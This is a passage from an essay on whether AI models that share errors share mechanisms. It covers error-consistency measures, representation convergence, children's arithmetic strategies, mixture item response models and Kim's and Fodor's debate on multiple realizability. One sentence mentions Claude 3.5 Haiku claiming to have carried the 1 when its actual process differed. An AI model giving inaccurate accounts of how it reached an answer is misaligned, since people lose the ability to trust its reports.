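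Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the form of kappa but calculates the observed and expected agreement differently. The observed agreement is

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to an option o, and the sum runs over the options. The result is how often the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

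c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average of 1/(n − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right option, and n is the number of options. This assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Then

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models answer two questions with four options each. Both get the first question right and the second wrong, so error consistency is 1 whichever wrong options they choose. If each model assigns probability 1 to its chosen option, but they choose different wrong options, they agree on only one question, so c_obs is 0.5. The expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/3, or 0.33, so CAPA is 0.25.

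| Wrong options chosen | Probability on each chosen option | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Different | 100% | 1 | 0.25 |
| The same | 70%, with 10% on each other option | 1 | 0.33 |
| Different | 70%, with 10% on each other option | 1 | 0.08 |

In the third row, the two models have identical probabilities, but CAPA is only 0.33. CAPA therefore rises with confidence as well as similarity, which complicates comparisons between less confident and more confident models.

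### The trend with capability

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used difficult questions from the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and from 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models had a higher average CAPA. This trend appeared in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

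Confidence can't explain the whole trend, because the trend also appeared when the researchers ignored the probabilities and compared only the chosen answers. But we should expect some rise in shared errors whatever mechanisms the models use. A model that mostly guesses makes random errors, so it can't share many with other models, and the sample runs from very small models such as Pythia-160M to Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 from late 2024.

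The trend might also arise because better models make their remaining mistakes on harder questions. Goel and colleagues found about the same CAPA at every level of difficulty, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. But they averaged over models of all abilities, so this doesn't show whether the trend would hold among questions of equal difficulty.

The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow users' requests. For the 7-billion-weight Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 8B, CAPA was 0.04 before this extra training and 0.17 after it. Goel and colleagues suggest that similar instruction data may explain the increase. They also found the tuned models overconfident, which may contribute. Architecture seemed to matter less. Before instruction tuning, Falcon3 was slightly more similar to Falcon Mamba, which has the same developer but a different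 architecture, than to Llama, a transformer like Falcon3.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. The data come from the Hugging Face leaderboard and Stanford University's leaderboard, Helm. The paper also uses regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to the agreement when the other features stay fixed.

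| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong options were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added by having the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by having the same architecture | 7.6 points | Not estimated |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

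Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. More accurate models tended to agree more, even when they came from different developers. The architecture figure is harder to interpret because open models with the same architecture often also share starting weights.

Some models may also be related in ways their developers haven't disclosed. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a direct relationship between the two models. Agreement this close looks more like the result of a shared origin than of two developers arriving at the same mechanism separately.

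In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The researchers subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings and found that the differences were strongly correlated across models. This evidence is weaker because the same human rating is subtracted from every model's rating. If a person rates a good candidate too low, every model that judges the candidate correctly appears to rate them too high.

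Shared errors cause practical problems even when their source is unknown. A model that grades another model's answers will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with an expected 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, however.

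### Newer models and Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. It reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

This figure is given without a formula, and its meaning depends on how it was calculated. If it is an average over pairs of failing models, random choices would give 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the baseline is higher. Two failing models choosing at random would average 67%, and a single failing model would always count as 100%.

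Shared errors make majority voting less accurate. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3% of the time, less than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone at 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the right answer.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they take this as a sign that capability matters more than the developer. But this measure counts right answers as agreement, so accurate models tend to group together even if their errors differ. Opus and Gemini, with accuracies of 86.9% and 90.5%, must agree on at least 77% of the questions, while the minimum for Opus and Sonnet is 67%.

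### Why the errors coincide

Multiple-choice tests include wrong options meant to tempt people, and some are more tempting than others. Suppose that on every Helm question, three quarters of the models that fail choose the same wrong option, and an eighth choose each of the other two. Two failing models that choose independently would then agree 59% of the time, very close to the average that Kim and colleagues observed. Tempting options could also produce the trend with accuracy, because a weak model guesses, while a better one rules out the absurd options and is left with the plausible wrong one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the right one.

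Mistakes in the answer key also produce shared errors, and they matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on three questions in a hundred, and that models answer all three correctly. Those three questions are a small part of the total for a model with 40 answers marked wrong, but half the total for a model with six. Two very accurate models could therefore appear to share many errors on questions that both answered correctly. Manrique and colleagues found one defective item among their hardest, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Other hard items asked about a document that the models had not received, or about a court ruling from after their training.

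A test without answer options removes the first of these explanations, because the models have no tempting option to choose. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Each model answered each question about 350 times, so its typical error on a question could be separated from random variation. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Even with this common tendency removed, the models' typical errors had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, meaning that the models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

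Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the shared errors either. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions changed the average error per question by only 5.3%. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that shared training text and properties of the questions remain possible causes. Models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than other models, so any training text that caused the shared errors would have to be common to most developers.

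Models that learn from the same text don't necessarily develop the same mechanism. If a popular website gives the wrong height for a mountain, one model might memorise the number while another estimates the height from neighbouring peaks whose heights came from the same site. Both would be wrong in the same direction. By contrast, the BERT copies learned from the same examples but treated swapped sentences differently.

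The leaderboard results are good evidence that many language models have the same weaknesses, but they provide little evidence that the models reach their answers in the same way. Most of the questions test knowledge or mix several skills, so a shared error rarely shows which procedure produced it.

### Are models converging inside?

Models might also share errors because they represent the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. If so, a model trained on photographs and one trained on text would represent the relations between cats, dogs and lorries in similar ways.

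Because neurons in different networks don't correspond, researchers compare how each network arranges the same set of inputs. Local measures check whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities between inputs. If one network places "cat" at a distance of 1 from "dog" and 2 from "lorry", and another places it at distances of 1 and 50, then "dog" is the nearest neighbour of "cat" in both networks, but the overall geometry differs.

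In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that model size can inflate these scores. Wider layers change the score that unrelated representations get by chance. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 chances of a good match, and two 80-layer networks offer 6,400. Gröger and colleagues therefore compared each score with scores for shuffled inputs. After this correction, the rise in global similarity with model size largely disappeared, but the rise in shared neighbours remained. They call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it refines the Platonic one without refuting it.

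*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction can remove the global trend because it is applied to the best match over many layers. On this view, global convergence is still an open question. The same paper notes that the original evidence for the hypothesis came from neighbour overlap, a much weaker condition than a common representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that different measures give inconsistent results.

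*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a more direct problem for inferring a shared mechanism from similar representations. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and did not extend to the computations that produce the answer. The models were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models, with random weights, had an average CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and the paper concludes that training makes representations less alike. But size can distort CKA, so the safer conclusion is that a raw score of 0.612 is not evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

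*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, accepts that models may converge on similar statistics of their data, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from that convergence. Models that learn from similar data could also share its accidental correlations.

### The same function with different representations

Whether similar behaviour requires similar representations is easier to study in networks simple enough for exact mathematics. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed linear networks with two layers of weights, which compute

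ŷ = W₂W₁x

The matrix W₁ turns the input x into the hidden representation h = W₁x, and W₂ turns h into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. But this changes h to Qh, and unless Q only rotates or reflects, it can also change how similar the hidden representations of two inputs are.

For example, two networks might both return a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) unchanged. Network A stores the pair as it is. Network B stores (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and subtracts the second value from the first to recover x₁. A represents the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) at right angles, while B represents them as (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45° apart. No test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two networks. Conversely, a third network could store the pair as A does but output it in the opposite order, so its hidden representation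 would match A's exactly while its function differed.

Braun and colleagues describe every way such a network can fit its training data perfectly. Most of these solutions barely constrain the hidden representation. In one, the network sorts items into a hierarchy correctly while its hidden layer arranges them in the shape of an elephant. The data determine the pattern of similarities only under extra conditions, such as making the weights as small as possible. Of the two networks, only A meets this condition. The squares of its weights add up to 4, compared with 6 for B, so weight decay would favour A.

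They also found that requiring a network to be robust to noise in its weights forces it to use a representation that reflects its task. Requiring good performance on new inputs or robustness to noise in the input does not. Their simulations of nonlinear networks agreed with these results, although the proofs cover only two-layer linear networks.

Two large models could thus have similar representations because training favours small or robust weights, even if many other representations would support the same behaviour. A difference in representation can also matter less than it seems. Networks A and B, for example, differ only by a change of coordinates, so many researchers would regard them as two versions of one mechanism.

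## Different strategies among human test-takers

Psychologists face the same problem with people, since two pupils can get equal marks by different methods. As well as marking each answer right or wrong, a psychologist can time it and ask the pupil how she reached it.

### Children's addition

For about 15 years, most researchers accepted that children in the first two years of school add small numbers by starting from the larger number and counting up by the smaller one. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". Researchers called this the min strategy because the smaller number (the minimum) determines how many counts the child needs. If children add this way, their solution times should rise in a straight line with the smaller number. Many studies found this pattern, in Europe and North America and in both standard and special education.

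In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) explains why the account was nevertheless wrong. In an experiment published the year before as *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*, he timed children's answers and asked them how they had solved each problem. When he averaged the times over all trials, he got the familiar straight line. But the children reported five strategies, including counting from one and remembering the answer, and most children used at least three. They reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

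Siegler then split the solution times by the strategy each child reported. On trials where children said they had counted up from the larger number, the min account explained 86% of the variance in solution times. For every other reported strategy, it explained less than 40%. The reports therefore seem largely accurate, since a child who made up a method afterwards would be unlikely to have produced times that matched it.

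Averaging can hide the mixture of strategies. Suppose that children count up on 40% of trials, taking one second to start and one more for each count, and remember the answer on the other 60%, which always takes one second. The average time is then 1.8 seconds when the smaller number is 2 and 2.6 seconds when it is 4. The averages rise in a straight line by 0.4 seconds per count, so a researcher might conclude that children count 2.5 numbers a second, when in this example they count only one.

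Strategies varied within individual children as well as between them. *Modeling Student Strategy Usage with Mixed Membership Models* (Galyardt, 2012) cites Siegler's 1987 experiment, in which 99% of children used more than one strategy. Their choices also depended on the problem. Young children find it harder to count on from an arbitrary number than to count from one, and they count up from the larger number more often for 9 + 1, where this saves nine of the ten counts, than for 5 + 5, where it saves five. Among older children, *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems* (Lemaire and Brun) reports nine strategies in both third and fifth grade for sums such as 34 + 68, with individual fifth graders using more of them than individual third graders.

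Siegler and a student, Eric Jenkins, also watched children discover the min strategy. They chose nine four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing it and gave them seven problems a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the nine discovered it. Its use grew most when the researchers introduced sums such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one. Within two sessions, the min strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which children counted, and the children kept using it after the researchers went back to ordinary problems.

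Some of these children said they had counted from one even though they had audibly started at the larger number. People's reports can be wrong in much the same way as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1. Siegler could trust the reports in his earlier experiment because he could check them against the solution times.

### Equal scores on the balance scale

In another of Siegler's tasks, a child sees weights on pegs on either side of a balance and predicts which side will go down. The correct method is to multiply each weight by its distance from the centre and compare the results. Siegler proposed that children move towards this method through simpler rules. At first they look only at the weights. Next they use distance, but only when the weights are equal. Later they consider both on every problem, but have to guess when one side has more weight and the other side's weight is farther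 from the centre.

The table shows each rule's chance of a correct answer on three such conflicts, if a guess is equally likely to be "left", "right" or "balance".

| Left side | Right side | Correct answer | Weight only | Guess in conflicts | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weights at distance 2 | 2 weights at distance 3 | Left | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 weights at distance 1 | 2 weights at distance 3 | Right | 0% | 33% | 100% |
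| 3 weights at distance 2 | 2 weights at distance 3 | Balance | 0% | 33% | 100% |

A child who looks only at weight and a child who guesses when weight and distance conflict would each get one of the three problems right on average. The child who looks only at weight is less advanced but does better on the first problem, because the heavier side goes down. Accuracy on problems like this one should therefore fall before it rises again as children's understanding improves.

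The rules assume that a child uses one method throughout, but the addition studies cast doubt on this. In *Latent-response Rasch models for strategy shifts in problem-solving processes*, Rijkes and Kelderman used balance-scale answers from 484 Dutch children aged 12 and 13 to compare hypotheses about how children shift between strategies during the task.

### Turning a shape or comparing its parts

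Adults differ in similar ways on tests of spatial ability. In one kind of item, the test-taker sees a drawing of a three-dimensional object and must decide whether a second drawing could show the same object turned in the plane of the page. Mislevy and Verhelst (1987), in *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies*, draw on earlier research that found two ways to solve such items. Some people turn the object in their minds until it matches. Others instead reason about its features one by one.

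The two methods make different items hard. For people who mentally rotate the object, solution time rises roughly linearly with the angle, and the log-odds of success also change roughly linearly. For people who compare features, difficulty should depend on the number of features instead. A test intended to measure how well people visualise objects may therefore measure analytic reasoning in some of them, and we can't identify those people from their total scores.

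### The Rasch model and its mixtures

Standard test theory has no place for such differences. An item response model gives the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The simplest is the Rasch model, which has one number for each person, the ability θ, and one for each item, the difficulty b:

P(right) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 0.5 chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 0.73 when ability is higher by 1 and 0.27 when it is lower by 1. Since each item has only one difficulty, the order of the items from easy to hard is the same for everybody.

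In 1990, Rost, in *Rasch Models in Latent Classes*, removed this restriction. His mixed Rasch model divides people into groups, called latent classes because nobody observes who belongs to which. The Rasch model holds within each group, but each group has its own item difficulties. For a person of ability θ in group g, the chance of getting item i right is

p_ig(θ) = exp(θ − b_ig) / (1 + exp(θ − b_ig))

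Let x be a person's full pattern of answers, with xᵢ equal to 1 if item i is right and 0 if it is wrong. The probability of that pattern in the whole population is

P(x) = Σ_g π_g ∫ Πᵢ p_ig(θ)^xᵢ · (1 − p_ig(θ))^(1 − xᵢ) · f_g(θ) dθ

Here π_g is the share of people in group g and f_g is the distribution of ability in that group. The product gives the probability of the pattern for one person, the integral averages that probability over the abilities in the group, and the sum combines the groups. A computer searches for the shares, difficulties and ability distributions that make the observed patterns most probable.

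Two items are enough to show what the model can detect. Suppose their difficulties are −1 and 1 in group A, and 1 and −1 in group B. A person of ability 0 then has the following chances of answering each item correctly.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Group B | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |

The expected totals are equal at every other ability too, because both groups face one item of each difficulty. If the groups are the same size and have the same abilities, equal numbers of people will solve each item. An ordinary Rasch model will then estimate the same difficulty for both items, even though the items differ in difficulty for every test-taker.

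The pattern of answers provides the evidence for the groups. At every ability level, 88% of group A members with exactly one right answer got item 1 right, compared with 12% of such members of group B. Someone who solved only item 1 therefore has an 88% chance of belonging to group A. Solving both items or neither gives no evidence about a person's group. On a long test made of such items, two people of ability 0 would have an error consistency of 0.21 if they were in the same group and −0.21 if they were in different groups.

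Rost's method needs no prior assumptions about the groups' sizes or which items each group finds hard. Mislevy and Verhelst (1990) start with a theory of the strategies. They specify which features make an item hard under each strategy, then estimate from the data how common each strategy is. In an invented test of three spatial items, the difficulties are as follows.

| Item | Difficulty if turning the object | Difficulty if comparing features |
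|---|---|---|
| Turned by 60°, three features to match | −1 | 2 |
| Turned by 120°, two features to match | 0 | 0.5 |
| Turned by 180°, one feature to match | 1 | −1 |

Suppose three quarters of people turn the object and one quarter compare features, and one person misses the first item but solves the other two. This pattern is unlikely for someone who turns the object, because the first item is the easiest for that method. The probability that this person compared features therefore rises from 25% to 72%. With only three items, there is still a 28% chance that the person turned the object.

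In the second approach, researchers define the groups before collecting data, using a theory that predicts which items each strategy makes hard. If Rost's method finds two groups, researchers still have to work out what the members of each group have in common.

### What the groups may be instead

Test-takers who guess can form a separate group. Mislevy and Verhelst simulated 1,200 people answering four items, 1,000 of them according to the Rasch model and 200 by guessing. A model with one group passed the usual test of fit, but it placed the item difficulties too close together because random answers blur the difference between easy and hard items. A model with a separate group for guessers recovered the difficulties almost exactly and estimated the share of guessers at 16.4%, close to the true 16.7%.

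The same simulation shows how hard it is to classify individuals. Only people with all four answers wrong were more likely to be guessers than not. Even someone whose single right answer was on the hardest item had a 52% chance of not having guessed. The method estimated the number of guessers well because it divided each person between the two groups in proportion to these probabilities. If the researchers had assigned each person to the more likely group, they would have concluded that guessers never get anything right.

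Assuming the wrong distribution of ability can also make one group of test-takers look like two. Many item response models assume that ability follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. Suppose half of a school has had extra lessons, so that abilities cluster around −1.5 and 1.5, but every pupil uses the same method and finds the same items hard. A model with two groups will fit better than a model with one bell curve. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of methods for finding items that work differently in different groups, show that this better fit is not evidence of different response processes. If the item difficulties are the same in both groups, the formula for the two-group mixture reduces exactly to the formula for a single group whose abilities have two peaks.

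In *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that wrongly assuming a normal distribution of ability can bias estimates of both item difficulty and people's abilities. They list several reasons why abilities may not follow a normal distribution, such as tests that are too easy for the best candidates. To separate differences in ability from differences in how groups respond to the items, Wallin and Huang recommend fitting three models to the same answers. The first has one group, the second has groups that differ only in ability, and the third also lets some item difficulties differ between groups. The results suggest that the groups respond to the items differently only if the third model outperforms the second.

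Even then, the answers don't fully determine which items differ. Wallin and Huang give an example with two groups and five items. For people of equal ability, the first three items are equally hard in both groups, but the fourth is easier for the second group by 0.6 and the fifth by 0.8. The answers would be exactly the same if the second group's abilities were all higher by 0.8, the first three items were harder for it by 0.8, the fourth was harder by 0.2 and the fifth was equally hard, so more data from this test can't show which description is right.

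Researchers can choose between them by assuming that most items work alike in all groups. In *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, Wallin and Huang (2026) build this assumption into a method for rating scales that favours solutions in which few items differ. They advise caution if differences are widespread, which is a serious limitation for studies of strategy because a change of strategy can alter the difficulty of every item, as in the three-item spatial test. The answers still determine how the relative difficulty of two items changes between groups. In the two-item example, the second item is harder than the first by 2 in group A and easier by 2 in group B, and no shift in ability can explain that reversal.

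A reversal might still reflect differences of degree. Suppose a test contains geometry and vocabulary items, and everyone has some of each ability. Which half a person finds easier, and by how much, will depend on how their two abilities compare, and this varies continuously across people. *A Relation between a Between-item Multidimensional IRT Model and the Mixture Rasch Model* proves that a model with several abilities of this kind is formally equivalent to a mixture of Rasch models with a continuous range of groups. A researcher who fits a two-group model to such data will get two groups, much as a cut-off divides the trainable-attention networks into Clocks and Pizzas although they are spread along a range.

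On personality questionnaires, the groups may differ in response style, such as a preference for the ends of the scale, or in how they understand the wording. Wallin and Huang describe the groups in their rating-scale method as model-based response groups and say that the groups' meaning needs external validation. They also warn in their review that the search may find different groups from different starting points, so researchers should repeat it, as with the search for circuits.

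### Response times, reports and designed items

Response times can provide some of that external evidence. Molenaar and de Boeck (2018), in *Response Mixture Modeling*, drop the usual assumption that an item has the same properties for fast and slow responses, an assumption that can fail when people use different processes. Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, add response times to a mixture model because they help separate the groups. Their model also assigns a strategy to each answer instead of each person, since someone who exaggerates on one question may answer the next honestly.

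But response times need interpreting too. Wallin and Huang point out in their review that a quick response may come from fluency, guessing or lack of interest. Siegler's times were more informative because his hypothesis specified how they should rise with the smaller number.

Researchers can also write items that are easy under one strategy and hard under another. Mislevy and Verhelst use an example from Gentner and Gentner's research on how people think about electricity. Some people imagine current as flowing water, while others imagine a crowd pushing through turnstiles into a stadium. The water analogy helps with problems about combining batteries but suggests a wrong answer for resistors in parallel, while the crowd analogy helps with resistors but not with batteries. With enough problems of both kinds, a teacher could infer which analogy a student uses and plan lessons accordingly.

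Test items can be designed to reveal when people switch strategies, if they switch systematically. Suppose the items get steadily harder for people who mentally rotate the object and steadily easier for people who compare features. Someone who always picks the easier method will do well at both ends and worst in the middle, a pattern that neither strategy produces alone.

Test developers usually avoid items that distinguish between strategies, because such items make the total score less reliable. Mislevy and Verhelst therefore think a conventional test is unlikely to reveal which strategy a person used, although differences between someone's scores on several tests might. They suggest that their simulation would have separated the guessers far better with about 50 items than it did with four.

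### Differences between people and processes within a person

In the Rasch model, a 0.73 chance of solving an item might mean that a particular person would solve it on 73% of attempts, if she could forget each attempt before the next. It could also mean that 73% of people with her ability would solve it, even if each of them would always succeed or always fail. One test given once to many people can't distinguish these readings.

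In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden concluded from this gap that a model of differences between people need not describe the process in any one person. If the model fits, ability may explain why Anna scores higher than Ben. It doesn't follow that something inside Anna works as the model describes and raises her own score when it increases. The model could fit equally well if everyone had the same internal process, if different people had different ones, or if a person's ability never changed.

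The relationship between two variables across people can even be the opposite of their relationship within one person. Pupils who work quickly may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are better at arithmetic, yet any one of them may make more mistakes when she hurries.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar gave a statistical version of the argument in 2004. The structure of differences between people matches the structure of changes within each person only if the same statistical model describes everyone and stays the same over time. People who are learning don't meet the second condition. He concluded that psychologists have to measure each person repeatedly to understand individual processes.

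Disputing part of Borsboom and his colleagues' position, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued in *If Intelligence Is a Cause, It Is a Within-Subjects Cause* (2015) that if differences in ability cause differences in scores, then changing a person's ability must be able to change that person's score. This is a good reason not to treat ability as both a cause and a mere summary of differences, but it doesn't establish the process by which ability affects scores. Practice might improve two children's scores equally by making one count faster and helping the other remember more sums.

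Another response is to build the model from the steps of a process. Mislevy and Verhelst cite Gerhard Fischer's study of a calculus test, which predicted each item's difficulty from how many times a student must apply each of seven rules. If the number of steps predicts difficulty well, students probably do something like those steps. This is stronger evidence than a good fit with freely estimated difficulties, but Siegler's experiment shows that it isn't conclusive. The min account also predicted performance from the number of steps, and it fitted the averages for 15 years, although children used the min strategy on only about a third of trials.

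### Item response models of AI systems

Researchers now also apply item response models to AI systems. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) treats language models as test-takers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects. It extends the Rasch model by letting items differ in how sharply they separate strong language models from weak ones. Its method can combine right-or-wrong records with the probability a language model gives to the correct option, where that probability is available.

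This is an ordinary item response model with one group, which assumes that each question has the same properties for every language model. Takayama and Shimizu state this assumption and define ability as performance on a particular benchmark under a particular testing procedure, not as a general measure of reasoning. When they applied the method to records from the Hugging Face and Helm leaderboards, they found response patterns characteristic of model families and systematic shifts in ability between the two testing procedures. Like shared errors, these family patterns do not necessarily come from a shared strategy.

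Unlike a person, a language model can be given the same question many times in separate sessions with no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers can measure variation within one system as well as between systems. However, Takayama and Shimizu note that repeated answers from one model don't count as additional test-takers, and that tens or hundreds of distinct models give much less precise item estimates than large samples of people. A mixture model would need a separate set of item difficulties for each group, estimated from even fewer language models.

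## Whether a capability with many mechanisms supports prediction

People want to know whether a model can add so that they can predict how it will do on new sums. If different models add by different mechanisms, one model's success may be no reason to expect another's. A property that supports this kind of prediction is usually called projectible, meaning that if some things with the property behave in a certain way, that is a reason to expect the same of others with it.

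### Kim's argument from jade

Putnam and Fodor used multiple realizability to defend psychology as a science that does not reduce to physics. Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted their premise but used it to argue against their position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* counts his argument among the main recent developments in the debate.

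His example was jade. People once took it for a single mineral, but it is two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and concluded that jade is green. They then discover from their records that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite.

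Applied to pain, the argument runs as follows.

1. Scientific laws are projectible, so a category that belongs in a law must be projectible too.
2. A category that merely joins unlike kinds is not projectible, as jade shows.
3. If pain is multiply realized, then being in pain is equivalent, as a matter of natural law, to being in one of several physical states, such as one in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians.
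4. Regularities about pain hold because of how those physical states work.
5. If the states are unlike, a regularity found in human pain is no reason to expect the same in Martians.
6. Pain in general is therefore not a scientific kind. There can be a science of human pain and a science of reptile pain, but no single science of both.

Kim defends the second step by showing what would follow if it were false. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) gives a medical version of this argument. Suppose 50,000 patients with arthritis have taken ibuprofen and it helped them all. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus". If their cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, although nobody in the data had lupus.

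Kim's argument depends on how unlike the realizers are. One might object that any category can be split in this way, and that emeralds are projectible even though every emerald is either African or non-African. Kim replies that emeralds from different continents are alike in the ways that matter for their colour. A category that can be described with "or" can still support prediction, as long as its members are alike in the relevant ways.

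Kim also argues that each instance of pain can cause only what its physical realizer can cause, since otherwise new causal powers would appear from nowhere. He adds that sciences group things by their causal powers, so two pains whose realizers have different powers belong to different scientific kinds.

Kim thinks human psychology is possible because human brains happen to be similar enough. If they were not, each person might need a separate theory. He also allows a psychology of all species, provided that people treat it as a list of separate psychologies and are "careful, above all, with your inductions". McClamrock rejects Kim's argument in *Emergence Unscathed* (1993) and notes that it would steer the search for a scientific psychology towards more reductive theories.

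The jade story depends on how the geologists got their samples. If a tenth of the world's jade were nephrite and they had drawn a million pieces at random, about 100,000 would have been nephrite. If all million pieces were green, that would be good evidence about both minerals, even if nobody could tell them apart. Kim's argument is strongest against predictions about realizers that the sample could not have included, such as Martians or models that nobody has trained yet.

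### An open list of realizers

Fodor replied in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997) that jade and pain are different kinds of category. Jade is disjunctive, meaning that it is either jadeite or nephrite, and glass made to look and behave like jade would still not be jade. Pain is multiply realized, so its list of realizers is open. If a hypothetical silicon creature had a state that did what pain does, that state would be pain. On this view, the problem with jade need not apply to pain.

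Block thinks the distinction helps Kim, because an open list can include realizers that nobody has imagined, and evidence about the known ones seems even less informative about those. This is a fair objection to using openness as a defence, because defining a property by its role guarantees only that its realizers fill that role.

Fodor's other reply is that sciences other than physics do find reliable regularities among physically very different things. *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer, 2009) discusses Fodor's favourite case, Gresham's law about money, which is supposed to explain why Germans hoarded gold in the 1920s when large amounts of paper money entered the economy. Fodor admitted he could not explain why such regularities exist: "I don't even know how to think about why."

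Loewer finds it immensely implausible that these laws are extra facts, independent of the laws of physics. He contrasts this with the more modest view that physics fixes every regularity and the other sciences describe the ones that people notice and can study. Even on that view, a biologist can have good evidence for a biological law without knowing how physics produces it.

Fodor's reply shows that a variety of mechanisms does not by itself rule out a general law. If a generalisation has held for many different models, that record is evidence for it, even if no one has traced their circuits. But the reply doesn't show which untested generalisations will hold.

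Louise Antony and Joseph Levine argued in *Reduction with Autonomy* (1997) that a higher-level science can keep its own laws even if lower-level mechanisms account for every instance of its properties. Block describes a pattern that shows how this is possible. Suppose every model that adds by mechanism A can also subtract because A handles negative numbers, and every model that adds by mechanism B can also subtract because B includes a second table. "Models that add can also subtract" is then true of both groups, for different reasons.

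This answers the complaint that a general law is redundant once each case has its own explanation. It doesn't answer the jade argument, because a law can be true of both groups and still be hard to confirm. An evaluator who had tested only models with mechanism A would have no reason to expect the results in the second table from the other models. To generalize from one group to the other, she needs a reason why both should have the property.

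### Selection, design and the Disney Principle

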